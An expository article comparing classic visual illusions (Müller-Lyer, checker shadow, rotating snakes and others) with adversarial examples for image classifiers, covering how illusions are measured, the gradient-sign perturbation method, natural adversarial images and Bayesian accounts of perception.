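# Visual illusions as natural adversarial examples for human vision

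## What counts as an illusion and what counts as an adversarial example

A visual illusion is a systematic difference between what a person sees and what they would measure. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal, or a printed pattern seems to turn. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system err. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too faint for people to notice that cause an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) to give a wrong answer. Psychologists have studied illusions since the mid-nineteenth century, and work on adversarial examples in neural networks began around 2013. In both cases, a visual system that works well nearly all the time makes an error that anyone can reproduce, so researchers have asked whether the two are the same kind of thing.

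The comparison needs a definition on each side, and the older subject has the less settled one.

### Defining a visual illusion

A percept is what a person sees, as opposed to what is physically there. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, found "illusion" extraordinarily hard to define, because physics describes a world so unlike its appearance that defining illusions as a "departure from reality" would make almost every percept an illusion. Gregory settled for defining them as systematic discrepancies from simple measurements made with instruments such as rulers, photometers and clocks.

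Whether a percept is wrong depends on which measurement it is compared with. The checker shadow figure shows a checkerboard with a shadow across it. A dark square in the light and a light square in the shadow are printed in the same gray, yet the shadowed one looks much lighter. A photometer held to the page gives equal readings for both, so by that measurement the percept is wrong. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, objects that the light coming off a surface doesn't determine how reflective the surface is, because the illumination varies too. On a real board in a real shadow, people who saw one dark and one light square would be right. Rogers concludes that the word "illusion" has no coherent definition, and that most so-called illusions are either the ordinary workings of perception or the result of showing people impoverished drawings.

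In *The Nature of Illusions*, Tyler (2022) responds to earlier statements of Rogers's view. He reserves the word "illusion" for percepts that observers can personally check and find aberrant, for instance by laying a straightedge along a line that looks tilted. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, also defends a narrower notion of illusion. According to Rogers's summary, Todorović's core test is whether an unchanged target looks different when only its surroundings change.

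Rogers's objection is a good reason not to call a percept illusory without saying which quantity is misperceived. The objection is weaker against Gregory's definition if the definition names that quantity. In the checker shadow, for example, viewers misperceive the gray printed on the page but not the paint on the depicted squares. Classifiers raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what their right answer is.

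### The stock figures

Much of the evidence comes from a small number of figures.

| Figure | What is on the page | Percept |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | Two equal lines, one with fins that spread outward from its ends, one with fins that fold back over it | The line with outward fins looks longer |
| Ponzo | Two equal horizontal bars, one above the other, between lines that converge toward the top | The upper bar looks longer |
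| Ebbinghaus | Two equal discs, one in a ring of large discs, one in a ring of small discs | The disc among large neighbors looks smaller |
| Checker shadow | Two squares of identical gray, one of them inside a drawn shadow | The shadowed square looks lighter |
| Rotating snakes | Still rings of small patches in a repeating order of light and dark | The rings turn, mostly away from the point of gaze |
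| Kanizsa triangle | Three black discs, each with a wedge missing | A white triangle with sharp edges lies over the discs |
| Necker cube | The twelve edges of a transparent cube in outline | The cube flips between two positions in depth |

The inducer is the part of a figure that causes the misjudgment, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure or the converging lines in the Ponzo figure. Researchers still dispute why most of these figures work. Gregory sorted them by appearance. He called the Müller-Lyer figure a distortion, the Kanizsa triangle a fiction and the Necker cube an ambiguity. The cube fits the definition of an illusion badly because its outline is compatible with both perceived positions, so measuring it can't show that either percept is wrong.

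### Measuring the strength of an illusion

Experimenters measure an illusion by finding the physical setting at which two unequal things look equal. This setting is called the point of subjective equality, and its distance from true equality is the size of the illusion.

Bunce, Gray and Cook (2021), in *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*, ran a simple version online with 30 people. Their figure had no lines, only arrowheads and pairs of small circles. Each trial showed two gaps between circles, side by side, for 800 milliseconds, and participants then pressed a key to report which gap was wider. The right-hand gap, the standard, stayed the same, while the left-hand gap, the comparison, took one of seven widths between 70% and 130% of the standard. In one condition, arrowheads stood outside the standard's circles with their points touching them,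 which reproduces the outward fins. In another, the arrowheads stood between the circles. A third condition had no arrowheads and served as the control image, a version of the figure without an effective inducer, which should produce no illusion. Each participant completed 420 trials, 20 for each width in each condition.

The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers:

P(comparison looks wider) = Φ((c − PSE) / σ)

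Here c is the width of the comparison, PSE is the point of subjective equality, σ sets how gradually the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because Φ equals one half at zero, the PSE is the width at which the participant picks the comparison half the time.

If the standard gap were 100 mm, then on the group averages the comparison would have to measure 116.5 mm to look equal with arrowheads outside the circles, and 85.8 mm with arrowheads inside. The figure for the control image was 97.7 mm, a small bias that may be partly because the standard was always on the right. Compared with the control, the outside arrowheads made the gap look 18.8 mm wider and the inside ones made it look 11.9 mm narrower. With the outside arrowheads, a participant with the average curve would usually judge a 110 mm comparison to be narrower than the 100 mm standard.

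The steepness of the curve measures how small a difference a person can detect. Mazuz, Kessler and Ganel (2023), in *The BTPI*, define this just noticeable difference as half the distance between the 25% and 75% points of the curve. In their online tests, the Ebbinghaus illusion averaged about 44%, against a just noticeable difference of 7.5%. The illusion was about six times as large as the just noticeable difference, so poor resolution cannot explain it. It was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between illusion sizes on two consecutive days.

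Many laboratories use a quicker procedure in which the participant adjusts one element until it looks equal to the other. Someone who knows the figure could correct for the illusion, so Le, Chouinard and colleagues (2026), in *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population*, told participants that they wanted to know how the display had tricked their eyes and were not looking for a perfect match. They calculated an index from the settings, (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the perceived sizes in the two halves of the figure and zero means no illusion. The averages from Bunce and colleagues give (116.5 − 85.8) / (116.5 + 85.8), or about 0.15.

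Such numbers describe a particular drawing more than a named illusion. Le and colleagues used a plain line version of the Ponzo figure and found it the weakest of the four illusions they tested, while Mazuz and colleagues placed the bars on a background rich in depth cues and measured an effect of about 45%. One illusion also can't represent the rest, since Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, found that the strengths of 13 illusions hardly correlated across 30 people.

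### Defining an adversarial example

Let x be an image, written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the category that a classifier assigns to it. Suppose that this category is correct. A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one for each pixel value. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example within a budget ε if

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

while the correct answer for x + δ remains what it was for x.

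The expression ‖δ‖ₚ is the Lp norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. It is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. With p = 1 this is the total amount of change, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. The largest change dominates the sum as p approaches infinity, so the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computers usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice in this research, lets every value move by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a mid-gray value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Any number of pixels can change.

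The definition does not require that people fail to notice the perturbation or that they disagree with the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) correct both misunderstandings and point out that either requirement would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition. People could see the perturbations in their study, which changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

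The condition about the correct answer is harder to verify. Elsayed and colleagues take the label that people gave the clean photograph and assume that it stays correct after a small perturbation. The line lengths in a Müller-Lyer figure can be checked with a ruler, but human judgment is the only standard for labeling a photograph of a cat. If an image misled everyone, even with unlimited time to look, nobody could say what the right label was.

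The Müller-Lyer fins are literally a perturbation too. Adding them to two plain lines of equal length changes the percept but not the correct answer ("equal"). However, the fins are a large change by the L∞ norm, even though they cover little of the picture. Black fins on white paper alter the pixels they cover by the full range, about 32 times the 8/255 budget, and leave the rest unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues remark that illusions generally do not resemble small perturbations of natural images.

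### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave both the standard recipe for finding a perturbation and an argument for why one should exist. The recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The loss J, which training reduces, is high when a classifier with parameters θ does badly on image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The method uses only the direction. It moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up where an increase raises the loss and down where a decrease raises it.

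A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get a score, and outputs a label such as "cat" when the score is above zero. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by δᵢ shifts the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. The score rises as far as the budget allows when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, and it falls as far as possible when every sign is reversed. In both cases no term cancels another, so the size of the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values.

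A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each value, the score shifts by

(8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47.

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 10 means 99.995% confidence in "cat". The perturbation lowers that score to −37, although each pixel value contributes very little to the change. The shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at 8/255.

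The changes add up because their signs match those of the weights. With random signs, changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, the typical shift would then be (8/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.12. This is why a classifier can classify an image correctly despite visible noise but fail on a much fainter pattern that matches its weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that deep networks also failed, with error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Attackers have since moved from one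 step to many small ones, which do more damage. Training on adversarial examples has made classifiers more resistant but not immune.

The linear argument holds exactly for a linear classifier, but it is less clear whether it explains the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because engineers build these networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise and found that an image and its gradient-sign version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. For deep networks, the linear argument is at best part of the explanation, even though the gradient-sign method derived from it works.

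### Natural adversarial examples and the question about illusions

Some images fool a classifier without any perturbation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and kept only those that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified while giving the true category at most 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the network filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, a limit on how often any one misclassification could appear cut those to 1,452, and selection by eye left 80.

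DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. The researchers put human accuracy at roughly 90%, partly because people had already removed the unclear pictures. ResNet-50 fails because the pictures were selected from those it misclassified. DenseNet-121's failure is more informative, since it shows that the errors were not specific to one model. However, later models trained on far larger sets of captioned images, beginning with OpenAI's CLIP in 2021, classify most of ImageNet-A correctly.

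Hendrycks and colleagues traced many of the errors to associations that usually hold. Hummingbird feeders tend to appear with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and the networks reported the usual companion even when it was missing. Writers on illusions often describe human errors similarly. *BAIT* (2026), a paper on using illusions to hide phone data from onlookers, calls illusions by-products of efficient, predictive mechanisms rather than flaws, and says they appear when particular patterns defeat normally reliable shortcuts.

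The hummingbird feeder suggests that a single error can be both a natural adversarial example for human vision and a by-product of a good assumption, so the disagreement seems to be about how good the assumption is. If an illusion comes from a good assumption, that assumption should be right for the scenes people ordinarily meet, and a viewer without it should see those scenes less accurately. If the illusion is more like the 47-point shift, it comes from a sensitivity of the visual system that has no evident use to the viewer.

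A result from Bunce and colleagues makes a quick answer difficult. They replaced the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion with photographs of faces in profile. Two faces looking at each other from outside the gap made it look 119.6% of its true width, and two faces back to back inside it made it look 77.5%. The effect was smaller with whole bodies, at 105.6% and 90.5%. People are a very ordinary sight, and the researchers could not say whether any existing theory of the illusion applies to these images.

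## How illusions arise, and which kinds resemble adversarial perturbations

Even a single illusion has proved hard to explain, so researchers have often started by sorting illusions into classes, hoping that those in each class share a cause. The cause matters for the comparison with adversarial examples because two figures may produce similar errors at different stages of vision.

### Three ways of sorting illusions

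Gregory classified illusions by both appearance and cause. He named the appearances after errors of language: ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions. According to Rogers, one version of the classification listed physical, physiological and cognitive causes. The 1997 version splits the cognitive causes into general rules, such as those of perspective, and knowledge of particular objects, such as faces.

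| Cause | Ambiguity | Distortion | Paradox | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics (physical) | Mist | Mirage | Looking-glass | Rainbow |
| Neural signals (physiological) | Rivalry between the eyes | Café wall | Rotating spiral | Afterimages |
| General rules (cognitive) | Figure and ground | Müller-Lyer | Penrose triangle | Kanizsa triangle |
| Knowledge of objects (cognitive) | Hollow face | Size-weight | Magritte's mirror | Faces in the fire |

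The café wall illusion shows why Gregory wanted both dimensions. It consists of rows of dark and light tiles separated by thin gray "mortar" lines, with every other row shifted sideways. The mortar lines are parallel but look like the edges of long wedges. The illusion is a distortion, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, but it disappears when the mortar is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. Gregory concluded that it arises in early neural signals, where small distortions at each contrast edge add up along the row.

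Gregory admitted that there were hardly any experiments for assigning a figure to its cause. Wenderoth (1992), in *Perceptual illusions*, had already found an earlier version of the scheme inadequate and warned that words like "cognitive" can obscure more than they explain. Rogers suspects that "cognitive" illusions are just the ones nobody understands yet. That complaint is fair for the Müller-Lyer illusion, but less so for the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a normal face bulging outward. The effect is weaker when the mask is upside down, which is hard to explain unless vision uses some knowledge of faces.

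In 1976 Stanley Coren and colleagues tried to sort illusions without assuming any causes. They showed 45 figures to 221 people and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measurements that rise and fall together from person to person. The analysis produced five classes, which reduced to two broad ones, illusions of extent and illusions of shape or direction. However, Jastrzębowska and colleagues point out that nearly half of the figures were Müller-Lyer variants, and that these variants dominated two of the five factors. Variants of one figure correlate well with each other, so including many of them tends to produce a separate factor.

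Later factor analyses disagree about whether sensitivity to different illusions has a shared component. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023), in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, found one across ten illusions, whereas Jastrzębowska and colleagues found almost no correlation between different illusions. Factor analysis has been more informative within a narrow family of illusions. For lightness illusions, *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* (2025) separated contrast effects, in which a gray looks less like its surroundings, from assimilation effects, in which it looks more like them. Variants of White's effect formed their own group.

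Changizi, Hsieh and colleagues (2008), in *Perceiving the Present and a Systematization of Illusions*, proposed a classification of illusions and a single explanation for them. Visual signals take time to reach awareness, and on their theory the brain compensates during forward motion by perceiving the scene as it will look a moment later. If the delay is 100 milliseconds and a person walks at one meter per second, the image of an object two meters ahead grows by about 5% during the delay. A still drawing may contain features that usually mark the direction of travel, such as converging lines or high contrast, and the brain then corrects for movement that is not happening. In the Ponzo figure, the upper bar is closer to the point where the lines converge, so it looks as large as it would a moment later. The researchers combined seven such features with four effects, on perceived size, speed,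 contrast and distance, to form 28 classes, which they used to organize more than 50 kinds of illusion.

Briscoe (2010), in *Perceiving the Present*, objects that people standing still see these features all the time, so the brain would need separate evidence of movement before correcting for it. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the theory predicts that a disc among small neighbors looks larger, but not that a disc among large neighbors looks smaller. One of the 28 classes depends on reports that geometric illusions vanish when figure and background differ in color but not in luminance, but Briscoe cites a more careful study by Hamburger and colleagues (2007) in which nine illusions stayed just as strong. Changizi (2010), in *Response to Briscoe*, replied that the criticisms do not bear on whether the pattern exists. The equal-luminance result does seem to, since it removes the main evidence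 for one class.

### Four explanations of the Müller-Lyer illusion

Gregory attributed the Müller-Lyer illusion to depth scaling. An object's size is roughly its visual angle multiplied by its distance, so if two lines cover the same angle and the visual system treats one as 16.5% farther away, that line should look 16.5% longer. The line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room, where the edges of the ceiling and floor spread toward the viewer. The line with folded-back fins resembles the near corner of a building. On Gregory's account, these cues adjust perceived size even when the texture of the paper makes the drawing look flat. He reports that the distortion disappears when people see the figure, or a real corner that casts the same image, in true depth.

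Other evidence counts against depth scaling. Briscoe lists versions of the illusion that contain no slanted lines, and perspective cannot easily explain those. Rectangles could provide a further test. A rectangle that the visual system treats as nearer should look both shorter and thinner, so one that looked shorter but thicker would count against the theory.

A second explanation is that people cannot isolate the line, so they partly average its length with the rest of the figure. If the line is 100 mm long and each fin is 20 mm long, set at 45 degrees, each fin extends about 14.1 mm along the line. When the fins point outward, the distance between opposite fins is 100 mm where they meet the line and 128.3 mm at their tips, with an average of about 114 mm. When they point inward, the average is about 86 mm. The size of the illusion would depend on how much weight the fins receive.

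The visual system would produce the same result if it misplaced the ends of the line. It may locate each end at the center of the marks around it, which for a pair of fins is about 7.1 mm beyond the tip. Shifting both ends by that much makes a 100 mm line appear 114 mm long. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to mark a single end. People should misplace the mark if the visual system misplaces the ends, but not if it only averages lengths.

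Low-pass filtering could explain why the ends might be misplaced. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse variation in an image and removes fine detail, much as blurring does. After filtering, the fins and the tip merge into a blob centered beyond the true end, so a later stage that measures the distance between blobs gets the wrong length. Given the equal-luminance result, this explanation requires the filter to work on color as well as brightness.

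None of these averaging or blurring accounts, in its simplest form, fits all the findings. They predict equal and opposite errors for the two kinds of fins, but Bunce and colleagues measured a larger effect for the outside arrowheads than for the inside ones. Briscoe also reports that when a gap separates outward fins from the line, the line looks shorter than it is. Averaging predicts that it still looks longer, and blurring predicts no effect once the gap is wide enough.

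Several mechanisms may contribute, as Coren and Girgus argued in the 1970s for illusions in general. How closely the figure resembles an adversarial example depends on how much each one contributes. In the depth-scaling explanation, the fins are misleading evidence about distance, like the feeder that made a network detect a hummingbird that wasn't there. In the low-pass filtering explanation, the fins distort a measurement without providing evidence about the scene, which is closer to what an adversarial perturbation does.

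### Why the rotating snakes move

The rotating snakes illusion depends on signal timing. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes the illusory motion to contrast polarity (whether a patch is lighter or darker than its surroundings) and to microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements. It cites 2005 work by Bevil Conway and colleagues, whose explanation starts from the order of the luminance steps.

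In one illusion, a strip of patches repeats black, dark gray, white, light gray from left to right on a mid-gray background. Black and white differ most from the background, and nerve cells respond sooner to high contrast than to low contrast. Each time an eye movement refreshes the image, the signal from a black patch therefore arrives slightly before the signal from the dark gray patch on its right. Motion-sensitive cells compare the timing of neighboring signals, and they respond as if something dark had moved to the right. The white patch and the light gray patch on its right make these cells respond as if something light had moved the same way.

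The remaining neighbors also favor rightward motion. A white patch leads the dark gray patch on its *left*, which by itself would suggest leftward motion. But one of these patches is lighter than the background and the other is darker, and motion-sensitive cells tend to signal the opposite direction when contrast reverses between two places. Because all the steps favor the same direction, a ring of such patches appears to rotate.

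Reversing the order reverses the rotation. Repainting the light gray patches dark gray makes the sequence black, dark gray, white, dark gray, which is the same in both directions and gives the cells no consistent direction to signal. This explanation requires no assumptions about rooms, shadows or objects. The figure produces small timing differences that normally do little harm, and repeats them around the ring so that they all point the same way. Goodfellow's gradient-sign perturbation also works by making many small contributions add up in the same direction.

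### Six tests for the resemblance

A textbook adversarial perturbation has six properties. The system classifies a nearly identical image correctly, the change is small by a stated measure, people do not notice it, and the correct answer stays the same. An attacker finds the change by searching for one that fools the system, and the system then assigns the image to the wrong category. The table shows which of these properties some common illusions and two kinds of attack have.

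| Image | Similar image seen correctly? | Small L∞ change? | Unnoticed? | Correct answer unchanged? | Found by search against the observer? | Category error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign perturbation | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial patch | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Müller-Lyer | Yes, without fins | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ebbinghaus | Yes, without the rings | No | No | Yes | No | No |
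| Checker shadow | Yes, with the surroundings covered | No | No | Disputed | No | Partly |
| Rotating snakes | Yes, in a symmetrical order | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kanizsa triangle | Yes, with the discs turned | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer on size depends heavily on the measure. Take a grayscale Müller-Lyer figure of 500 by 500 pixels, with eight fins that are each 40 pixels long and 3 pixels wide. The fins cover 960 of the 250,000 pixels, or about 0.4%. Compare them with a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255:

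| Measure | Fins | 8/255 at every pixel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (largest change) | 1 | 0.031 | 32 |
| L2 (straight-line distance) | 31.0 | 15.7 | 2 |
| L1 (total change) | 960 | 7,843 | 0.12 |

The fins far exceed the L∞ budget, yet they involve only about an eighth as much total change, because the change is concentrated in a small part of the image. The change in the rotating snakes is also concentrated. If the dark and light grays have values of 64 and 192 on the 0–255 scale, repainting one as the other changes those pixels by 128 steps, 16 times the 8/255 budget, and leaves the other patches unchanged.

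Adversarial patches are visible, so the comparison is not ruled out by the fact that people can easily see the fins. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues printed a brightly colored sticker that, when placed beside a banana, made a classifier label the image a toaster. Researchers have since built patches against newer networks. Visibility still separates illusions from the faint perturbations that first drew attention to adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues list sensitivity to single pixels among the AI errors that have no human counterpart.

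Illusions and adversarial perturbations differ more in how people find them. An attacker can use the network itself to compute which change to each pixel would most increase its error. People found most classic illusions by noticing and tinkering, and the café wall illusion is named after a tiled building in Bristol. The rotating snakes fall in between, since Akiyoshi Kitaoka developed them by strengthening an older motion illusion and judging the results by eye. Researchers have only recently used computers to optimize images against models of human vision.

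A Müller-Lyer viewer still sees two lines and misjudges the length of one by perhaps 16%, whereas a classifier may mistake a cat for something unrelated. But this contrast comes partly from how each system reports its answer. The perturbation shifts a continuous score inside the classifier, and the category changes only when that score crosses a threshold. A length illusion also produces a wrong category when viewers are asked which line is longer and the true difference is small enough. The errors still differ in scale. In the earlier linear example, a score of 10 fell by 47 points. The standard length and size illusions are much smaller, even the version of the Ebbinghaus figure that Mazuz and colleagues measured at 44%.

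The rotating snakes illusion meets more of these conditions than the others in the table. The hollow face illusion is more like a natural adversarial example, because people see the inside of an unaltered mask as a normal face. Gregory reports that they do so despite shading and even depth information from both eyes, until they come within about a meter of the mask.

### Who sets the correct answer

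The checker shadow is marked "disputed" because the answer "different grays" is wrong about the pixels but right about the depicted surfaces. Covering the rest of the picture makes the squares look equal. If the question is about pixels, uncovering the picture changes what the viewer sees without changing the correct answer, as an adversarial perturbation should. But the surroundings are also evidence that the surfaces differ, so if the question is about surfaces, uncovering them corrects the viewer's answer.

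According to Rogers, Todorović defends his narrower notion of illusion by treating a picture as both a flat surface and a depiction of a scene. In Todorović's view, classical illusions are errors about real features of the flat surface, such as a length or a gray, and seeing depth in a painting is not such an error. Rogers replies that this boundary is arbitrary, because perspective cues make a realistic painting count as correctly perceived, while the same kind of cue in a Ponzo figure makes the percept an illusion.

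Rogers's strongest example is the Ames room, a distorted room built so that from one peephole it casts the same image as a rectangular room. No viewer or machine at that peephole could tell the two apart, so he sees no sense in calling the percept an error. Tyler answers that people can check in other ways, for example by having two people of equal height swap corners and watching them appear to grow and shrink.

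Tyler's reply justifies calling the room an illusion, but Rogers's point matters more for adversarial examples. An error reveals a weakness in a visual system only if the input contained enough information to avoid the error. The Ames room doesn't provide enough information when seen through the peephole. An altered cat photograph does, because people still recognize the cat, and so does the Müller-Lyer figure, because the ends of the lines are plainly visible and measuring them with a ruler gives the right answer.

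Rogers also suggests that an effect stops being an illusion once scientists understand it and becomes "just how the system works". Tyler objects that a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows the law of refraction. Likewise, Goodfellow's arithmetic fully explains why a linear classifier fails, but the classifier is still wrong. Zavagno (2023) describes an illusion as a clash between what people see and what they believe they should see, which avoids the language of error. That description suits human experience but gives no way to score a classifier that has no such beliefs.

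### Illusions as out-of-distribution errors

*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares illusions to the errors that trained networks often make on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike their training data. The essay treats the visual cortex as a network trained on the real world. In this account, the cortex compresses what the eyes receive into a summary of objects, using assumptions that usually hold, and an illusion is an input that breaks one of them.

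A commenter raised three difficulties with the analogy. Attackers can push a classifier toward almost any wrong answer, while illusions produce a small set of errors that people can easily interpret. Some adversarial inputs are very hard to detect, while most illusions are easy to catch. And after people develop defenses against one class of adversarial input, a new class that is slightly harder to stop tends to appear, whereas illusions seem easier to list.

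The reply was that finely tuned perturbations may exist for individual human brains without working on other people, just as many attacks work on only one model. People can also move around a picture, which changes their view of it, and most adversarial images stop working when transformed. On this view, the familiar illusions are the few that generalize. Gregory (1968), in *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, noted that distortions of size and shape have the same direction and much the same extent in virtually all observers. The claim about individual brains is harder to assess because nobody can compute the gradient of a living person's visual system. The failure to find arbitrary human errors is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

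The discussion also covered the checker shadow illusion. An AI system asked whether the two squares are the same color would need to know whether the question is about the image or the scene, and ideally it would ask. The essay's defender added that an illusion should be strongest where the generalization behind it has been most useful. Shadow illusions would then be widespread, and the Müller-Lyer illusion could vary with the surroundings people grow up in.

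That argument weakens the case for calling illusions "out of distribution". The label fits the hollow face, since faces are almost never hollow, and probably the rotating snakes, whose precise repetition is rare outside art. But shadows on patterned surfaces are common, and so are people in profile, like those who made gaps look distorted in the experiment by Bunce and colleagues. A visual system can misjudge these images despite ample experience with similar ones. That experience probably causes the checker shadow error, because in most scenes a surface in shadow that reflects as much light as one outside it really is lighter.

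## Illusions as the errors of good inference

The idea that useful experience can cause errors goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the 1860s that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) describes his view of a percept as a best guess about the world, given sensory data and prior experience. On this view, an illusion is a good guess that happens to be wrong. Testing the idea requires a definition of "best" and a rule for how much past experience should count. Modern versions usually define the best guess as the one with the smallest average error and use probability theory to weight past experience.

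### Bayes' rule and the checker shadow

The light that reaches the eye from a matte surface is roughly the surface's reflectance (the share of light it reflects) multiplied by the illumination. Suppose that the light square in the checker shadow figure has a reflectance of 0.6 and lies in a shadow with 50 units of illumination, while the dark square has a reflectance of 0.3 and receives 100 units. Then

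0.6 × 50 = 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The eye receives 30 units of light from each square. Many other combinations of reflectance and illumination would give the same result, such as 0.4 × 75, so measuring one square more carefully cannot reveal its reflectance.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible scene after a measurement:

P(scene | measurement) = P(measurement | scene) × P(scene) / P(measurement).

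P(scene) is the prior, the probability assigned to each state of the world before the current image is considered. P(measurement | scene) is the likelihood, the probability of the sensory measurement under each state of the world. The left-hand side is the posterior, which combines the two. The denominator is the same for every scene and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

The 30 units are equally likely from light paint in shadow and from dark paint in full light, so the evidence favoring one over the other has to come from the surroundings. Suppose that a soft-edged dark band across the neighboring squares is 19 times as likely if the square lies in shadow as if it lies in full light. If the two scenes were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of light paint in shadow is 19/20, or 95%, and the best guess is a light square. The true explanation, a flat page printed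 with equal grays under even light, would produce the same image. Only its prior counts against it, because ink that imitates a shadow so well is rare outside pictures. When a photograph leaves the lighting unclear, people may disagree about an object's color, as they did about a photograph of a dress in 2015.

Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, tested whether learning to judge the reflectance of surfaces is enough to produce illusions. They trained small neural networks on computer-generated scenes with uneven lighting. The networks became accurate but also made errors like those people make, including lightness contrast. White's illusion, in which a gray looks more like its surroundings, appeared only when the training scenes were three-dimensional. Nobody had built the illusions into the networks, so illusions can result from learning to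 judge surfaces well.

### Why faint patterns look slow

Speed is a case simple enough to work out in full. Suppose that an observer measures a speed v with a random error that follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of width σ. Suppose too that most things are still or slow, so that the prior is a bell curve centered on zero with width σp. The posterior for a candidate speed u is proportional to

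exp(−(v − u)² / 2σ²) × exp(−u² / 2σp²).

This product is largest where the pull toward the measurement, (v − u)/σ², equals the pull toward zero, u/σp². Solving for u gives the best estimate:

v* = v · σp² / (σp² + σ²).

If the measured speed is 10 and the prior width is 4, the estimated speed is 10 × 16/17, or about 9.4, when the noise is 1, and 10 × 16/32, or 5, when the noise is 4. Lower contrast presumably makes motion harder to measure, so faint patterns should look slower, and they usually do. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

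The biased estimate is more accurate on average. If speeds follow the prior, an observer with noise of 4 who relied on the measurement alone would have a mean squared error of 16. The biased estimate halves that to 8. With noise of 1, it only reduces the error from 1 to 0.94, so a good observer should rely on the prior much less.

Weiss and colleagues applied the same reasoning to moving images. Through a small window, only the part of an edge's motion at right angles to the edge is visible. If that direction is 60 degrees away from the true direction of travel, the edge seems to move at half its true speed. Many velocities are compatible with what is visible, so in their model the likelihood for a small patch containing an edge forms a blurred line in the space of possible velocities, and the blur is greater at low contrast. At a corner, the likelihood is a compact blob around the true velocity.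 The model multiplies the likelihoods from all patches by a prior that favors slow speeds and takes the most probable velocity as the percept. Its one free parameter is the ratio σ/σp.

The main demonstration used a rhombus moving horizontally. A narrow one appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move horizontally at both. Older rules for combining edge motions could explain these percepts only by switching between rules. In the model, the sides of a narrow rhombus give two nearly identical lines of possible velocities. The lines cross at the true velocity, but slower, diagonal velocities lie close to both. When low contrast blurs the lines, the prior shifts the estimate toward those slower velocities. The lines for a fat rhombus cross at a wide angle, so slower velocities lie farther from at least one line and the prior has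 little effect on the perceived direction.

Three people then viewed low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and reported the direction of motion with a mouse cursor. The model fitted their responses closely, and the pattern held when the researchers varied the free parameter a hundredfold. The experiment could have shown the model to be wrong, because no value of the parameter would make it predict that people see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than high-contrast ones.

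Weiss and colleagues compared the model with six sets of published data on moving lines, gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) and plaids (two gratings laid over each other). They adjusted the parameter by hand for each experiment and kept it constant throughout that experiment. In one experiment, a participant saw certain faint plaids move about 55 degrees away from their true direction, and the model made a similar error. It was less accurate on the exact relation between contrast and perceived speed. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior.

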